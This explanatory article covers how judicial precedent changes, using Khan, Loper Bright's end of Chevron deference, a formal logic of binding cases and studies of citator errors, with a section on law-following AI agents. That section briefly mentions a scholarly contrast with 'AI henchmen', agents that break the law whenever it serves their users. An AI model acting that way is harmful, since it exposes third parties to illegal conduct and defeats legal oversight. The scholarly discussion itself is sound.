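# Tracking judge-made law and shifts in judicial precedent

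## How courts make law and how that law changes

Much of the law in the United States comes from judges. A court that decides a dispute usually gives written reasons, and later courts follow those reasons in similar disputes. Lawyers call the earlier decision a precedent and the practice of following it *stare decisis* (Latin for "to stand by things decided"). Judges built large parts of contract and accident law this way. They also shape statutes by deciding what a legislature's general terms mean for a particular business or person. If courts later settle on a different meaning, the law changes but the statute's text does not, so a person or machine that reads only the statutes will miss the change.

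### One dispute in three courts

*State Oil Co. v. Khan*, a Supreme Court opinion written by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1997), shows how this happens. Barkat Khan and his company leased a gas station from State Oil and bought gasoline at State Oil's suggested retail price, less 3.25 cents a gallon. Khan could charge drivers more than the suggested price but had to give the excess to State Oil, so the contract in effect set a maximum price. When Khan fell behind on the lease payments, State Oil moved to evict him. Khan sued, arguing that the arrangement was illegal price fixing.

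Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws "every" contract "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this to mean only unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most business arrangements under a "rule of reason", which means they examine the actual effect on competition. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without examining that effect. In 1968, in *Albrecht v. Herald Co.*, the Supreme Court added maximum resale prices to the practices illegal per se.

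The federal trial court in northern Illinois nevertheless ruled for State Oil, finding no per se violation and no proof of harm to competition. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit reversed in 1996. Chief Judge Richard Posner wrote in the court's opinion that *Albrecht* was "unsound when decided," but the court still followed it. In November 1997 the Supreme Court overruled *Albrecht* without any change to the wording of Section 1. The vote was nine to none, according to the O'Connor Institute's *State Oil Company v. Khan et al*. The Court vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to be reconsidered under the rule of reason.

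### What binds, and whom

The *holding* of a case is the part of the decision that the court needed to resolve the case, and it can bind later courts. The holding of *Khan* is only that courts must judge maximum resale prices under the rule of reason. O'Connor added that the Court was not declaring all such prices lawful.

A *dictum* (plural *dicta*) is a remark that the court did not need for its decision, and it is not binding. Posner's opinion for the Seventh Circuit contains an example. The court found for Khan under *Albrecht*, so it did not need to add that Khan would lose if the rule of reason applied. When the Supreme Court later made the rule of reason apply, it did not treat the remark as settling whether Khan would lose, and left the appeals court to consider that question properly.

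Dicta can still matter because courts may use them to foreshadow a change in the law, as *Legal Reasoning* explains. In a 1990 case the Supreme Court wrote that it would "assume, arguendo" (for the sake of argument) that *Albrecht* was correct, and O'Connor later described those words as a signal of disfavor. The line between holding and dictum is also less firm than the definitions imply. UNC School of Government's *Holding or Dicta?* (2020) quotes a 1952 law review article which objected that the only statement strictly necessary to an appeal is the court's order. Taken literally, the usual test would therefore turn every reason a court gives into dictum. Lawyers read "necessary" more loosely and argue about how broadly to state a holding, a judgment that software for extracting holdings also has to make.

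Whether one court's holding binds another depends on their places in the court hierarchy. U.S. Courts' *Court Role and Structure* describes three main levels of federal courts. The 94 district courts find the facts and apply the law to them. The 13 courts of appeals above them check whether the trial court or a federal agency applied the law correctly. Twelve of these cover regions called circuits, and the other is the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court is at the top and also hears appeals from state supreme courts, as the Sixth Circuit's *Structure of the Federal Judiciary* notes. Each state has its own courts, and its highest court is the final authority on that state's law.

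A *binding precedent* is an earlier holding that a court must follow because of the court's place in this structure. Every federal court must follow the Supreme Court on federal law, and a district court must follow the court of appeals for its own circuit. Courts differ in how strictly they must follow their own earlier rulings, according to *Precedent and Jurisprudential Disagreement*. District courts do not consider themselves bound by theirs. Courts of appeals, which usually decide cases in panels of judges, are almost absolutely bound by theirs. A panel cannot overrule an earlier panel's published opinion, although the U.S. Department of Justice notes that it can suggest that the whole court rehear the issue "en banc". Such rehearings are rare.

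Everything else is at most *persuasive authority*, which a court may consider but need not follow. A Seventh Circuit ruling is only persuasive in California, so two circuits can read the same federal statute differently for years. Scholarship is also persuasive authority, and O'Connor relied heavily on economists and law professors who had criticized *Albrecht*. Much *soft law* is persuasive as well. This includes guidance, codes, policy statements and similar texts that influence conduct but aren't legally binding. Agencies' readings of statutes once carried more weight with judges under *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024 in *Loper Bright*.

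### How a case loses force

A decision can lose force on appeal, through a later case, or through legislation. The antitrust cases around *Albrecht* include examples of nearly every route. In 1977, for example, *GTE Sylvania* overruled *Schwinn*, a 1967 ruling against manufacturers who restricted where dealers could resell their goods.

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | A higher court decides the same case the other way | The Seventh Circuit reversed the trial court's judgment for State Oil |
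| Vacated | A higher court cancels the judgment, often sending the case back | The Supreme Court vacated the Seventh Circuit's judgment for Khan |
| Overruled | A court with the power to do so declares, in a later case, that a precedent is no longer law | *GTE Sylvania* overruled *Schwinn*; *Khan* overruled *Albrecht* |
| Abrogated by statute | A legislature replaces the rule that a case laid down | Congress could have done this to *Albrecht* but did not |
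| Limited | A later court confines the case to narrow circumstances | Several lower courts tried to limit *Schwinn* |
| Distinguished | A later court finds the facts or the legal question different and does not apply the case | In *Khan*, the Supreme Court found two baseball precedents beside the point, because they concerned an exemption peculiar to that sport |
| Criticized | A later court disagrees with the reasoning or result, perhaps without power to change it | The Seventh Circuit called *Albrecht* unsound |

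Lawyers use *negative treatment* for any later use of a case that weakens it, whether slightly or severely. Courts can distinguish a precedent repeatedly and leave it good law, meaning that people can still rely on its holding in a given court at a given time. Criticism by lower courts doesn't change a precedent's formal status. Overruling usually ends a precedent's authority, but it may apply to only part of the case. DocMcKee's *Legal Research*, a teaching guide, warns readers to check which issue the later court overruled, since it may not be the one they care about.

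Courts do not overrule precedents lightly. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists the usual grounds as faulty reasoning, unworkable standards, abandoned legal doctrines and outdated factual assumptions. The Supreme Court is especially reluctant to revisit its readings of statutes, a presumption known as statutory stare decisis. In *Khan*, Justice O'Connor gave that presumption less force, reasoning that Congress had expected courts to develop the Sherman Act case by case.

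To check whether a case is still good law, lawyers consult a *citator*, a service that lists later decisions citing the case and labels how they treat it. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and analysis phrases*, the key to one of the leading citators, uses "abrogated" for a case that a later decision "effectively, but not explicitly" overrules or departs from. Other lawyers would call this an *implied overruling*. Shepard's does not use the label for the effect of statutes, as other citators may, so a program that merges labels from several services can easily confuse the two meanings.

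### Other legal systems

In the United Kingdom, the Supreme Court's decisions generally bind the courts below. Its predecessor, the House of Lords, announced in 1966 that it was free to depart from its own precedents. India's constitution makes the law declared by its Supreme Court binding on all other courts. That court sits in benches of different sizes, and a smaller bench cannot overrule a larger one, so anyone tracking Indian law has to record how many judges decided each case. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, which start from legislated codes, a single judgment generally has no formal force in other disputes, though lower courts tend to follow a settled line of decisions from the highest courts. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is an exception because its rulings are binding.

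### AI agents that follow the law

Keeping up with court decisions matters for any AI system that answers legal questions, and it matters more for one that acts. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer, to serve their users loyally but refuse actions that would break a defined set of laws. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their users' interests.

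Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think such translation is unnecessary, because language models can already read statutes and opinions in ordinary English and search for current ones. They count "tracking relevant changes to the law" among the core tasks of a law-following agent. They give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and do not insist on perfect obedience to every law. They consider the case strongest for agents that exercise government power, where lawsuits after the event are a weak deterrent. They leave open whether an agent should act on its own reading of the law or on a prediction of what a court would decide.

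O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a better choice than a set of values chosen by the developer because democratic law has greater legitimacy, people broadly agree on where to find it, and it contains procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. The last advantage depends on courts, and an agent benefits only if it learns of a court's ruling and understands it.

Participants at a 2025 workshop in Cambridge discussed difficulties with the proposal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that the proposal needs reasonably reliable automated legal reasoning, since an agent that consulted a lawyer at every step would lose much of its usefulness. They also note that judges often deliberately omit parts of their reasoning from their opinions, which makes opinions imperfect data. A designer must also choose how the agent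 interprets legal texts, for instance whether it should follow their wording or their purpose.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a further danger, in which a single district judge's ruling changes the law for every law-following agent at once. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of district judges hear such disputes first. The ordinary rules of precedent already offer some protection, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another. That protection disappears if a developer sends the ruling to every agent as though it were national law.

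### What "automatic" updating leaves undone

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that one advantage of aligning AI systems with law is that law changes. A company that writes its own rules for an AI system has to revise them itself. Law, they say, updates "automatically" (their quotation marks) as legislatures enact, amend and repeal statutes and as courts interpret them.

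This is right about the target, but the system's knowledge of the target does not necessarily change with it. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems must still take in frequent and perhaps substantial changes, and that both the legal materials behind them and the tests of their compliance will need regular updating. A test written in October 1997 that treated *Albrecht* as good law would have marked correct answers wrong a month later.

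A system that watched only for amendments to the Sherman Act would have missed *Khan*, so it also has to find the court opinions themselves. One common method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to use in its answer. Kolt and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a system can query regularly updated collections of each jurisdiction's law while it runs.

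After finding the opinion, the system must read it correctly. It would be wrong to summarize the opinion as "Maximum resale prices are now legal," though that is a natural way to read it.

An agent must then apply the holding in the right place and at the right time. In 1996 a trial judge in the Seventh Circuit still had to follow *Albrecht*, despite Posner's criticism of it. After November 1997 *Khan* governed federal antitrust claims nationwide, including claims over contracts that predated it, such as Khan's own lease. The decision did not bind state courts interpreting their own states' antitrust acts. Deciding which jurisdiction's law governs can also be hard, since the user, the developer, the servers and the people affected may all be in different places.

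Researchers usually score tools that find and read cases by their precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the cases a tool flags that it flags correctly. *Recall* is the share of the cases it should flag that it does flag. Suppose sixteen cases in a collection have been overruled. A tool that flags ten cases as overruled, eight of them correctly, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Low precision leads an agent to discard good law, and low recall leaves it relying on overruled cases like *Albrecht*.

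## What one ruling changes and how to record it: the end of Chevron deference

*Khan* replaced one rule about one kind of contract, and a short database entry could capture most of that change. *Loper Bright*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024, is much harder to record. The Court ended the method that federal judges had used for forty years to review agencies' readings of statutes, but it kept the results that judges had reached by that method. A tool that marks all the old cases "overruled" wrongly shows their results as overturned too.

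### The two steps of *Chevron*

Congress often writes regulatory statutes in broad terms and leaves an agency to administer them. The Clean Air Act, for instance, regulates each "stationary source" of pollution, and someone has to decide what counts as one source. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the equipment at a plant as a single source, as though a bubble enclosed it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the regulation, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1984 in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

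The Court set out a two-step test. At step one, a judge used the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, Congress's answer controlled. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and had to accept any permissible agency reading, even one the judge would not have chosen.

A hypothetical statute requires a permit for "large vessels" but gives no length. The agency sets the minimum at 20 meters, but the judge thinks 30 meters is the better reading. Under *Chevron*, the judge had to uphold the 20-meter rule as long as it was reasonable.

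Later cases complicated the test. Deference generally applied only when the agency had used a formal procedure such as notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft rule and considers the public's comments. In *Brand X* (2005), the Court let agencies switch from one reasonable reading of a statute to another. An agency could also replace a court's earlier reading with its own, unless that court had called the statute unambiguous. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts still had to apply the test.

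### What the Court decided in *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court resolved two disputes about fishing boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service had required some boat owners to carry observers and pay for them. Two courts of appeals upheld the rule under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to overrule or clarify *Chevron*.

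Writing for six justices, Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how courts review agencies. Section 706 requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts concluded that judges must therefore use independent judgment. In his view, every statute has a single best meaning, and a court cannot adopt a reading that is merely permissible. In the vessel example, the judge would now apply the 30-meter reading.

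Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute that an agency administers, it implicitly leaves the agency to resolve that ambiguity. Roberts replied that many ambiguities are accidental, and that judges resolve ambiguous statutes themselves when no agency is involved. He also found that *Chevron* met the usual grounds for overruling, because nobody had reconciled it with the 1946 Act, judges could not agree on how much ambiguity was enough to require deference, and agencies' freedom to change their readings had made it hard to rely on.

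Agencies keep some discretion. Congress can tell an agency to define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or act where "appropriate". The court then decides how far that power extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. If Congress had written "large vessels, as the agency defines them", the 20-meter rule could survive. Judges may still give an agency's view *Skidmore* weight, which means respecting it in proportion to how persuasive it is.

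Roberts wrote that earlier holdings under *Chevron* that "specific agency actions are lawful" remain subject to statutory stare decisis. He added that a court may not overrule such a holding merely because the holding relied on *Chevron*.

The Supreme Court vacated both judgments and sent the cases back without deciding whether the fishing rule was lawful, so it would be wrong to report that the Court struck down the observer fee.

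### Why one "overruled" flag misleads

The Court overruled *Chevron*'s method for reviewing agencies but listed its Clean Air Act holding among the holdings that survive, so the opinion needs a separate label for each part. A lawyer can still cite *Chevron* for the EPA's power to use the plant-wide definition, but not to win deference for a new regulation.

The problem also affects the cases that applied *Chevron*, which courts had cited more than 18,000 times. If a program marks all of those cases as overruled, it discards holdings that the Supreme Court expressly protected. If it marks none of them, their reasoning still appears valid, and an AI system may reuse it in a new dispute.

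A careful record would also note whether the court decided each case at step one or step two of Chevron. At step one, the court found the statute clear and interpreted it without deferring to the agency, so the end of deference gives no reason to doubt the holding. The hard questions concern cases in which the court upheld the agency at step two.

Cases that agencies lost also need separate treatment, because Roberts's assurance covers only holdings that an agency acted lawfully. In *United States v. Uriarte* (2024), a federal trial judge in Illinois said he would have upheld certain guidance from the Sentencing Commission if he were "writing on a clean slate". He followed the Seventh Circuit's earlier ruling against the guidance because it was still binding precedent for him, even though Roberts's assurance did not cover it.

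### How courts have applied the ruling

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), published in the *Minnesota Law Review*, gives the earliest detailed count. Courts cited *Loper Bright* more than 400 times in its first six months. Craig examined all 149 citing decisions from state courts, the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals. She also examined the 121 district court decisions that Westlaw, a legal database, classed as engaging seriously with the ruling.

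Thirty-six of the lower federal court decisions dealt with the status of precedents that rested on *Chevron*. Thirteen applied the precedent as before, and fourteen mentioned the Supreme Court's assurance but did not need to use it. Seven cast doubt on a precedent, and two changed a precedent. Craig's notes name three cases in that last group, so even a careful reader can struggle to produce an exact count.

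Some of the seven doubtful decisions depart less from precedent than the label implies. In one, a Louisiana district court declined to follow rulings that were only persuasive authority for it. An Ohio district court went further in *Harding v. Steak N Shake*, declaring that decisions upholding a 1967 labor regulation under *Chevron* were "no longer good law". That is hard to reconcile with what Roberts wrote, so a program that learned the effect of *Loper Bright* from this opinion would get it wrong.

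Craig also found early disagreement about other forms of deference, and that courts blocked or sent back new agency rules in 31 of 37 direct challenges but mostly upheld agencies' orders in individual cases. Craig thinks many of the rules would have failed anyway. Among state courts, Hawaii's Supreme Court strongly criticized *Loper Bright*, while courts in states that had never adopted *Chevron*-style deference, or had already dropped it, tended to approve of the ruling.

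The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, reviewed 91 federal decisions from roughly the first 14 months after the ruling. Its analysis, *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era*, found that courts still shared no common framework for applying the ruling.

### What counts as a "specific agency action"

Much of the disagreement is over whether, under the wording of Roberts's assurance, a holding that upheld a regulation still protects it after the agency changes it.

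The Harvard Law Review's *How Much of the Regulatory State is Safe Post–Loper Bright?* compares two early answers. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered two readings by the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals in deportation cases. The court kept the Board's definition of a "single scheme" of crimes because it had deferred to that definition in 2019 and the Board still used it. The other reading concerned which thefts count as crimes of "moral turpitude". The court had accepted a narrow version in 2009, but the Board widened it in 2016. In *Lopez*, the court read the statute afresh and upheld the wider version because it found the Board's reasons persuasive.

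Whether a *Chevron*-era holding controls a new case can depend on what the agency did after the court ruled, so a tracker has to link each holding to the current text of the regulation. That text may change without a court's involvement.

*Tennessee v. Becerra* (2024) concerned federal grants for family planning. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court had found the statute ambiguous and upheld a regulation that barred grant recipients from giving abortion counseling. The government later required recipients to offer such counseling, and the Sixth Circuit upheld that requirement in 2023. In *Becerra*, the Sixth Circuit relied on *Rust* and its own 2023 decision when it refused to block the requirement. The Harvard Law Review essay reads the opinion as allowing an agency to choose any reading within the range that a court once found reasonable. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation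 reads it as protecting only the particular action that a court has already upheld. Both readings fit the outcome, since the Sixth Circuit had already upheld this regulation. If specialists cannot agree on which theory an opinion adopts, a program should not record one with confidence.

The Sixth Circuit took a narrower view in a 2025 case about net neutrality, the policy that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court had upheld an earlier Federal Communications Commission order classifying broadband. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that *Brand X* protected only that order, so it interpreted the statute itself and rejected the Commission's 2024 order.

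Each approach has a drawback. Nash (2025) argues that preserving agencies' old freedom would let some agencies choose among readings when others could not, depending on which had happened to win in court. Freezing the reading that a court upheld would give the old decisions more force than they had under *Chevron*, when the agency could still change its reading. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that people care more about stable rules than about equal treatment of agencies. It proposes that courts ask whether anyone relied on the old reading and whether Congress had accepted it.

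A large body of law is at stake. The government listed seventy Supreme Court cases that relied on *Chevron*, and agencies had won roughly fifty of them. A study of the courts of appeals found more than 750 decisions upholding agencies at step two between 2003 and 2013. Circuits disagree about whether their own readings of statutes deserve the extra protection of statutory stare decisis, though the ordinary rule that one panel cannot overrule another protects those readings somewhat. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, noted in April that a new Sixth Circuit case had again raised the question of how far *Chevron*-era precedents are protected.

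### How often agencies changed their minds

Roberts wrote that *Chevron* let agencies change position "as much as" they liked. In *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, Bressman and Stack (2025) examined how often agencies did so. They searched decisions from 2004 to 2024 by the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal regulations, and found 96 that upheld an agency's reading at step two. Each decision had confirmed that the statute was ambiguous, so the agency knew it was free to choose another reading. Bressman and Stack then traced the later history of each regulation.

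Three agencies reversed earlier positions. The Federal Communications Commission changed its classification of broadband. The Department of Labor changed its position on which union bodies had to file financial reports. The Department of Education dropped, and later restored, a rule that tested whether college programs prepared students for "gainful employment".

The number is low partly because Bressman and Stack counted a reversal only when an agency adopted a wholly inconsistent reading of the law. They did not count the gray wolf's moves on and off the endangered species list, for example, because the wildlife agency always read the law as allowing it to remove part of a species from the list. They also left out rules that no court had reviewed and decisions in individual cases, such as deportations. Agencies also had little time to reverse the rules that the court upheld near the end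 of the period.

Within those limits, the finding is good evidence that a court's approval usually settled the matter. Bressman and Stack argue that businesses and the public have relied on these settled readings, so courts should need an extraordinary justification to disturb them. The count supports the premise that people had something stable to rely on, but it does not establish the conclusion alone, because a reading can be stable for twenty years and still not be the best reading of the statute, which is now the test for new cases.

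The study also suggests that an agency probably still holds the reading a court upheld, which is a sensible starting assumption for a tracker. But most of the regulations had changed in some way, as agencies corrected errors, moved deadlines and revised unrelated parts. Bressman and Stack warn that even such routine amendments might reopen the question on the Sixth Circuit's narrow view. A tracker should therefore record whether an amendment affected the reading that the court upheld.

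Recent politics may make reversals more common. The Trump administration proposed removing a definition of "harm" to endangered species that the Supreme Court had upheld in 1995, arguing that the definition did not match the statute's single best meaning. E&E News' *Chevron’s demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* reports that environmental lawyers were preparing to argue that the 1995 decision still controls.

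### A formal model of which cases bind

In *Loper Bright*, unusually, the Court explained what it was overruling and what it was keeping. More often, a program has to work out a precedent's status from the relationships among cases. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows how to do this formally. A modal logic adds operators to ordinary logic for statements such as "this is true and always will be". The paper's aim is to check whether a machine-learning system's prediction about a new case is consistent with precedent.

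In their model, each case has a court, a place in time and an outcome, which is 1 if the plaintiff won, 0 if the defendant won and "?" if the case is undecided. The user also supplies a list of which cases are relevant to which. They deliberately leave "relevant" undefined, so the model does not compare facts.

**Which cases can bind.** A precedent is a relevant case that a court decided strictly earlier. Users may treat cases from the same day or week as simultaneous, since the second court would not have had time to read the first opinion. A precedent is potentially binding if its court has authority over the court deciding the new case. Let *H* be the set of court pairs in which one court ranks above another, *B* the pairs in which one binds another, and *I* the pairs that match each court with itself. For common-law systems, the model requires *H* ⊆ *B* ⊆ *H* ∪ *I*. Higher courts always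 bind lower ones, a court may also bind itself, and no court binds any other court that it does not outrank.

A court can overrule any court below it, but it can overrule itself only if its own decisions do not bind it. In the paper's version of the English system, the UK Supreme Court can overrule itself and the Court of Appeal cannot. A later case potentially overrules an earlier one if the earlier case was a precedent for it, the outcomes are opposite, and the later court had the power to overrule. The judges do not have to use the word "overrule".

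English lawyers call a decision *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care") if the court overlooked authority that bound it. In the model, a case is *per incuriam* if it went against a precedent still binding at the time and had no equally good precedent to support it. The same court may later ignore such a decision, but a lower court must still follow it.

After removing the cases that have lost their force, the model resolves any remaining conflict by following the highest court, and then that court's most recent decision. If two precedents of equal rank and date still disagree, it returns both outcomes.

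These rules interact, so one finding can change another. For example, there might be three decided cases on the same legal question and a fourth now before the Court of Appeal. Each earlier case is relevant to all the later ones.

| Case | Court and year | Winner | Result if the database lacks case B | Result if the database contains case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Court of Appeal, 2008 | Plaintiff | Binding | Overruled by B |
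| B | UK Supreme Court, 2014 | Defendant | Missing | Binding |
| C | Court of Appeal, 2018 | Defendant | *Per incuriam*, because it went against A | Binding |
| D | Court of Appeal, 2026 | Undecided | Plaintiff should win | Defendant should win |

Without case B, case C looks like a mistake because the Court of Appeal had to follow case A, its own 2008 decision, and did not. The program therefore discards C and follows A. Case B shows that the Supreme Court had already overruled A by 2018, so A no longer bound the Court of Appeal and C was correct. Leaving out B gave A and C the wrong status and the fourth case the wrong winner.

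An overruling can also lose its effect. Suppose the Court of Appeal appears to overrule a High Court decision, but a researcher then finds an earlier Supreme Court ruling that the Court of Appeal ignored. In the model, the Court of Appeal's decision loses its power to overrule, so the High Court decision is no longer overruled. A program should therefore recalculate each case's status whenever it adds an opinion, rather than store "overruled" as a permanent fact. The calculation always ends, because the links among decided cases are finite and never form a loop.

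Di Florio and colleagues describe their framework as theoretical and work through an abstract example rather than real cases. To suit the United States, it would need a separate branch of the hierarchy for each circuit, with a court of appeals sitting en banc placed above its ordinary panels.

A more basic limit is that the model gives each case one outcome and one status, so it must treat *Chevron* as either wholly overruled or wholly good law. A tracker could avoid this by applying the same rules to individual propositions. The two-step method and the Clean Air Act holding would then be separate entries from the same opinion.

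### When a court's ruling takes effect

The model orders cases by decision date and does not record when the underlying events happened. This is mostly the right choice for US civil cases, because a new ruling generally applies to earlier events, while a new statute normally governs conduct after its effective date. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, other courts must apply that rule in every case still open on direct review, even if the events happened before the ruling.

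The immigration case *Rangel-Fuentes v. Garland* shows the effect of ending *Chevron* deference. The Tenth Circuit relied partly on *Chevron* when it decided the case in April 2024. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in June. In July, as Craig notes, the Tenth Circuit vacated its decision and agreed to rehear the case, although neither the facts nor the immigration statute had changed.

The end of *Chevron* does not reopen finished cases, so the side that lost a suit in 2010 cannot litigate it again. Someone else may still bring a new suit against the same regulation, and *Corner Post*, decided in the same term as *Loper Bright*, made that easier. The Supreme Court held that the time limit for such suits starts when the regulation injures the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge a decades-old regulation. If a court upheld that regulation under *Chevron*, statutory stare decisis weighs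 against the challenge.

An AI system therefore has to distinguish the test courts applied in May 2024, which was *Chevron*, from the test a court would apply today to something an agency did in May 2024, which is *Loper Bright*. A database that ends *Chevron* on June 28, 2024 and matches each event to the law in force on its date will return the wrong test in the second case.

### A sample record

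A useful record describes one proposition, links to the others it affects, and states who has to follow the ruling. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (Barczewski, 2024) points out that *Loper Bright* governs how courts decide cases and does not legally bind Congress or the executive branch. Agencies still have an obvious reason to adapt. A surviving *Chevron*-era holding binds the same courts as before, so one circuit's ruling for an agency does not bind the other circuits (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

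The table gives a record for *Loper Bright* and a linked record for the part of *Chevron* that survives.

| Field | *Loper Bright* | *Chevron*'s Clean Air Act holding |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | A court may not accept an agency's reading of a statute simply because the statute is ambiguous | The EPA may let states treat a whole plant as one "stationary source" |
| Court | US Supreme Court | US Supreme Court |
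| Date | June 28, 2024; also reaches earlier events in civil cases that are still open | June 25, 1984 |
| Scope | Federal courts reviewing agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act; not state courts applying state law | All courts deciding whether that EPA regulation is lawful |
| Effect on earlier law | Expressly overrules *Chevron*'s two-step method | None |
| What survives | Earlier holdings that specific agency actions are lawful; discretion that Congress delegates; *Skidmore* weight | The result, but not the method that produced it |
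| Not settled | Whether the fishing rule is lawful; whether an old holding protects a regulation that the agency has since changed | Whether the holding would protect a different EPA definition |

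## Citators and how often they are wrong

Few lawyers have time to write a record like the one above for every case they cite, so they rely on a citator. The main ones in the United States are Shepard's (LexisNexis), KeyCite (Thomson Reuters' Westlaw), and BCite (Bloomberg Law). An AI system could look cases up in the same services or learn from their labels, but librarians who checked those labels against the opinions found many mistakes.

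### From citing decisions to colored signals

According to Kirschenfeld's *Yellow Flag Fever* (2016), the judge Joseph Story had the idea in the early nineteenth century of printing a letter beside each case in a table, such as D for doubted or O for overruled. Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, turned lists of later citations into a business in the 1870s, and KeyCite became a competitor in the 1990s.

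The modern services collect the later decisions that cite a case. Editors read what each later court wrote about the case and choose a label, and the service turns the labels into a colored signal beside the case in search results. For example, an editor would label the Seventh Circuit's 1996 opinion in *Khan* as criticizing *Albrecht*, which gives *Albrecht* a yellow signal at Shepard's. The label for the Supreme Court's opinion a year later would be "overruled," which gives it a red one. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes all three companies as employing teams of legal editors for this work, and LexisNexis advertises a 29-step editorial process.

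The companies use different phrases to describe how later courts have treated a case. Shepard's editors choose from a fixed list of phrases with published definitions, each tied to a color. For instance, "Questioned" means that a later court doubts whether the case is still valid because of something that has happened since, such as an overruling by a higher court. Its signal is orange. KeyCite's phrases come from the language of the opinions, and Kirschenfeld found no published definitions for them. He counted 57 different phrases among 227 cases with a yellow KeyCite flag.

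### What one signal for a whole case hides

KeyCite's red flag means that at least one point in the case is no longer good law, according to Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Tip of the Week*. The color does not show which point, so a lawyer could not tell from it that *Chevron*'s Clean Air Act holding survives.

Thomson Reuters has added a red-striped flag for cases that courts have overruled in part, with a link to the affected passage. This helps a good deal with opinions like *Chevron*, provided an editor has noticed that the overruling was partial and marked the right passage.

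Yellow signals can also hide a partial overruling. Kirschenfeld looked up *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, and found a yellow signal on both main services. KeyCite's worst label was "declined to follow" and Shepard's was "criticized". Bad Law Bot, a simple program that searched opinions for the stock phrases lawyers use to report a case's later history, had found an opinion stating that a 2003 decision overruled *Mulhall* "on other grounds". The overruling matters only to someone relying on the overruled part of *Mulhall*, who would have seen the same color as on a case that later courts had merely distinguished.

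### Hellyer's test of three services

Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, published the most thorough check of these services in 2018. He looked up 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit published in January 1984 in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. At least one service had labeled 357 citing relationships (pairs of an earlier case and a later one citing it) negative. He then read the later opinions and judged the treatment for himself.

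All three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40. Hellyer concluded that the result a lawyer gets for a case with negative treatment depends mainly on which service they use.

Legal Tech Monitor gives the overall failure rates Hellyer found as 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. A service failed if it left out a negative relationship, labeled it positive or neutral, or labeled it negative but described the treatment incorrectly, for example as "distinguished" when the later court had overruled the case. Hellyer accepted any label that a reasonable expert might choose and marked some relationships as ambiguous, so it is hard to dismiss the failures as disagreements over labels with similar meanings. Demir and Canbaz, who reused his data, had 329 relationships left after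 dropping the ambiguous ones.

The services also sometimes reported negative treatment where Hellyer found none. This happened in ten of the 239 relationships, out of 329, for which Demir and Canbaz could obtain the citing opinion. A lawyer has to spend some time reading the opinion to catch a false alarm, but a program that never reads it may discard a good precedent.

The decisions that the services left out were unpublished, and these matter less to most lawyers because courts generally don't treat them as binding. Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2019, was more troubled by the wrong labels. The US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample. Each of the three services mislabeled at least one of those overrulings, and one service mislabeled three. BCite failed most often overall, but Hellyer found the worst kinds of error in all three.

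**How a wrong label spreads.** Hellyer traced some of these mistakes into the labels on other citing relationships. This could happen with labels such as "overruling recognized by", which services use when a later opinion merely notes that another court has overruled the case. If an editor has recorded the Supreme Court's overruling decision as "distinguished", the next editor will find no overruling on file to connect with the later opinion, and may choose a milder label too. Westlaw's separate warning for cases that rely on an overruled precedent also depends on the first overruling being recorded.

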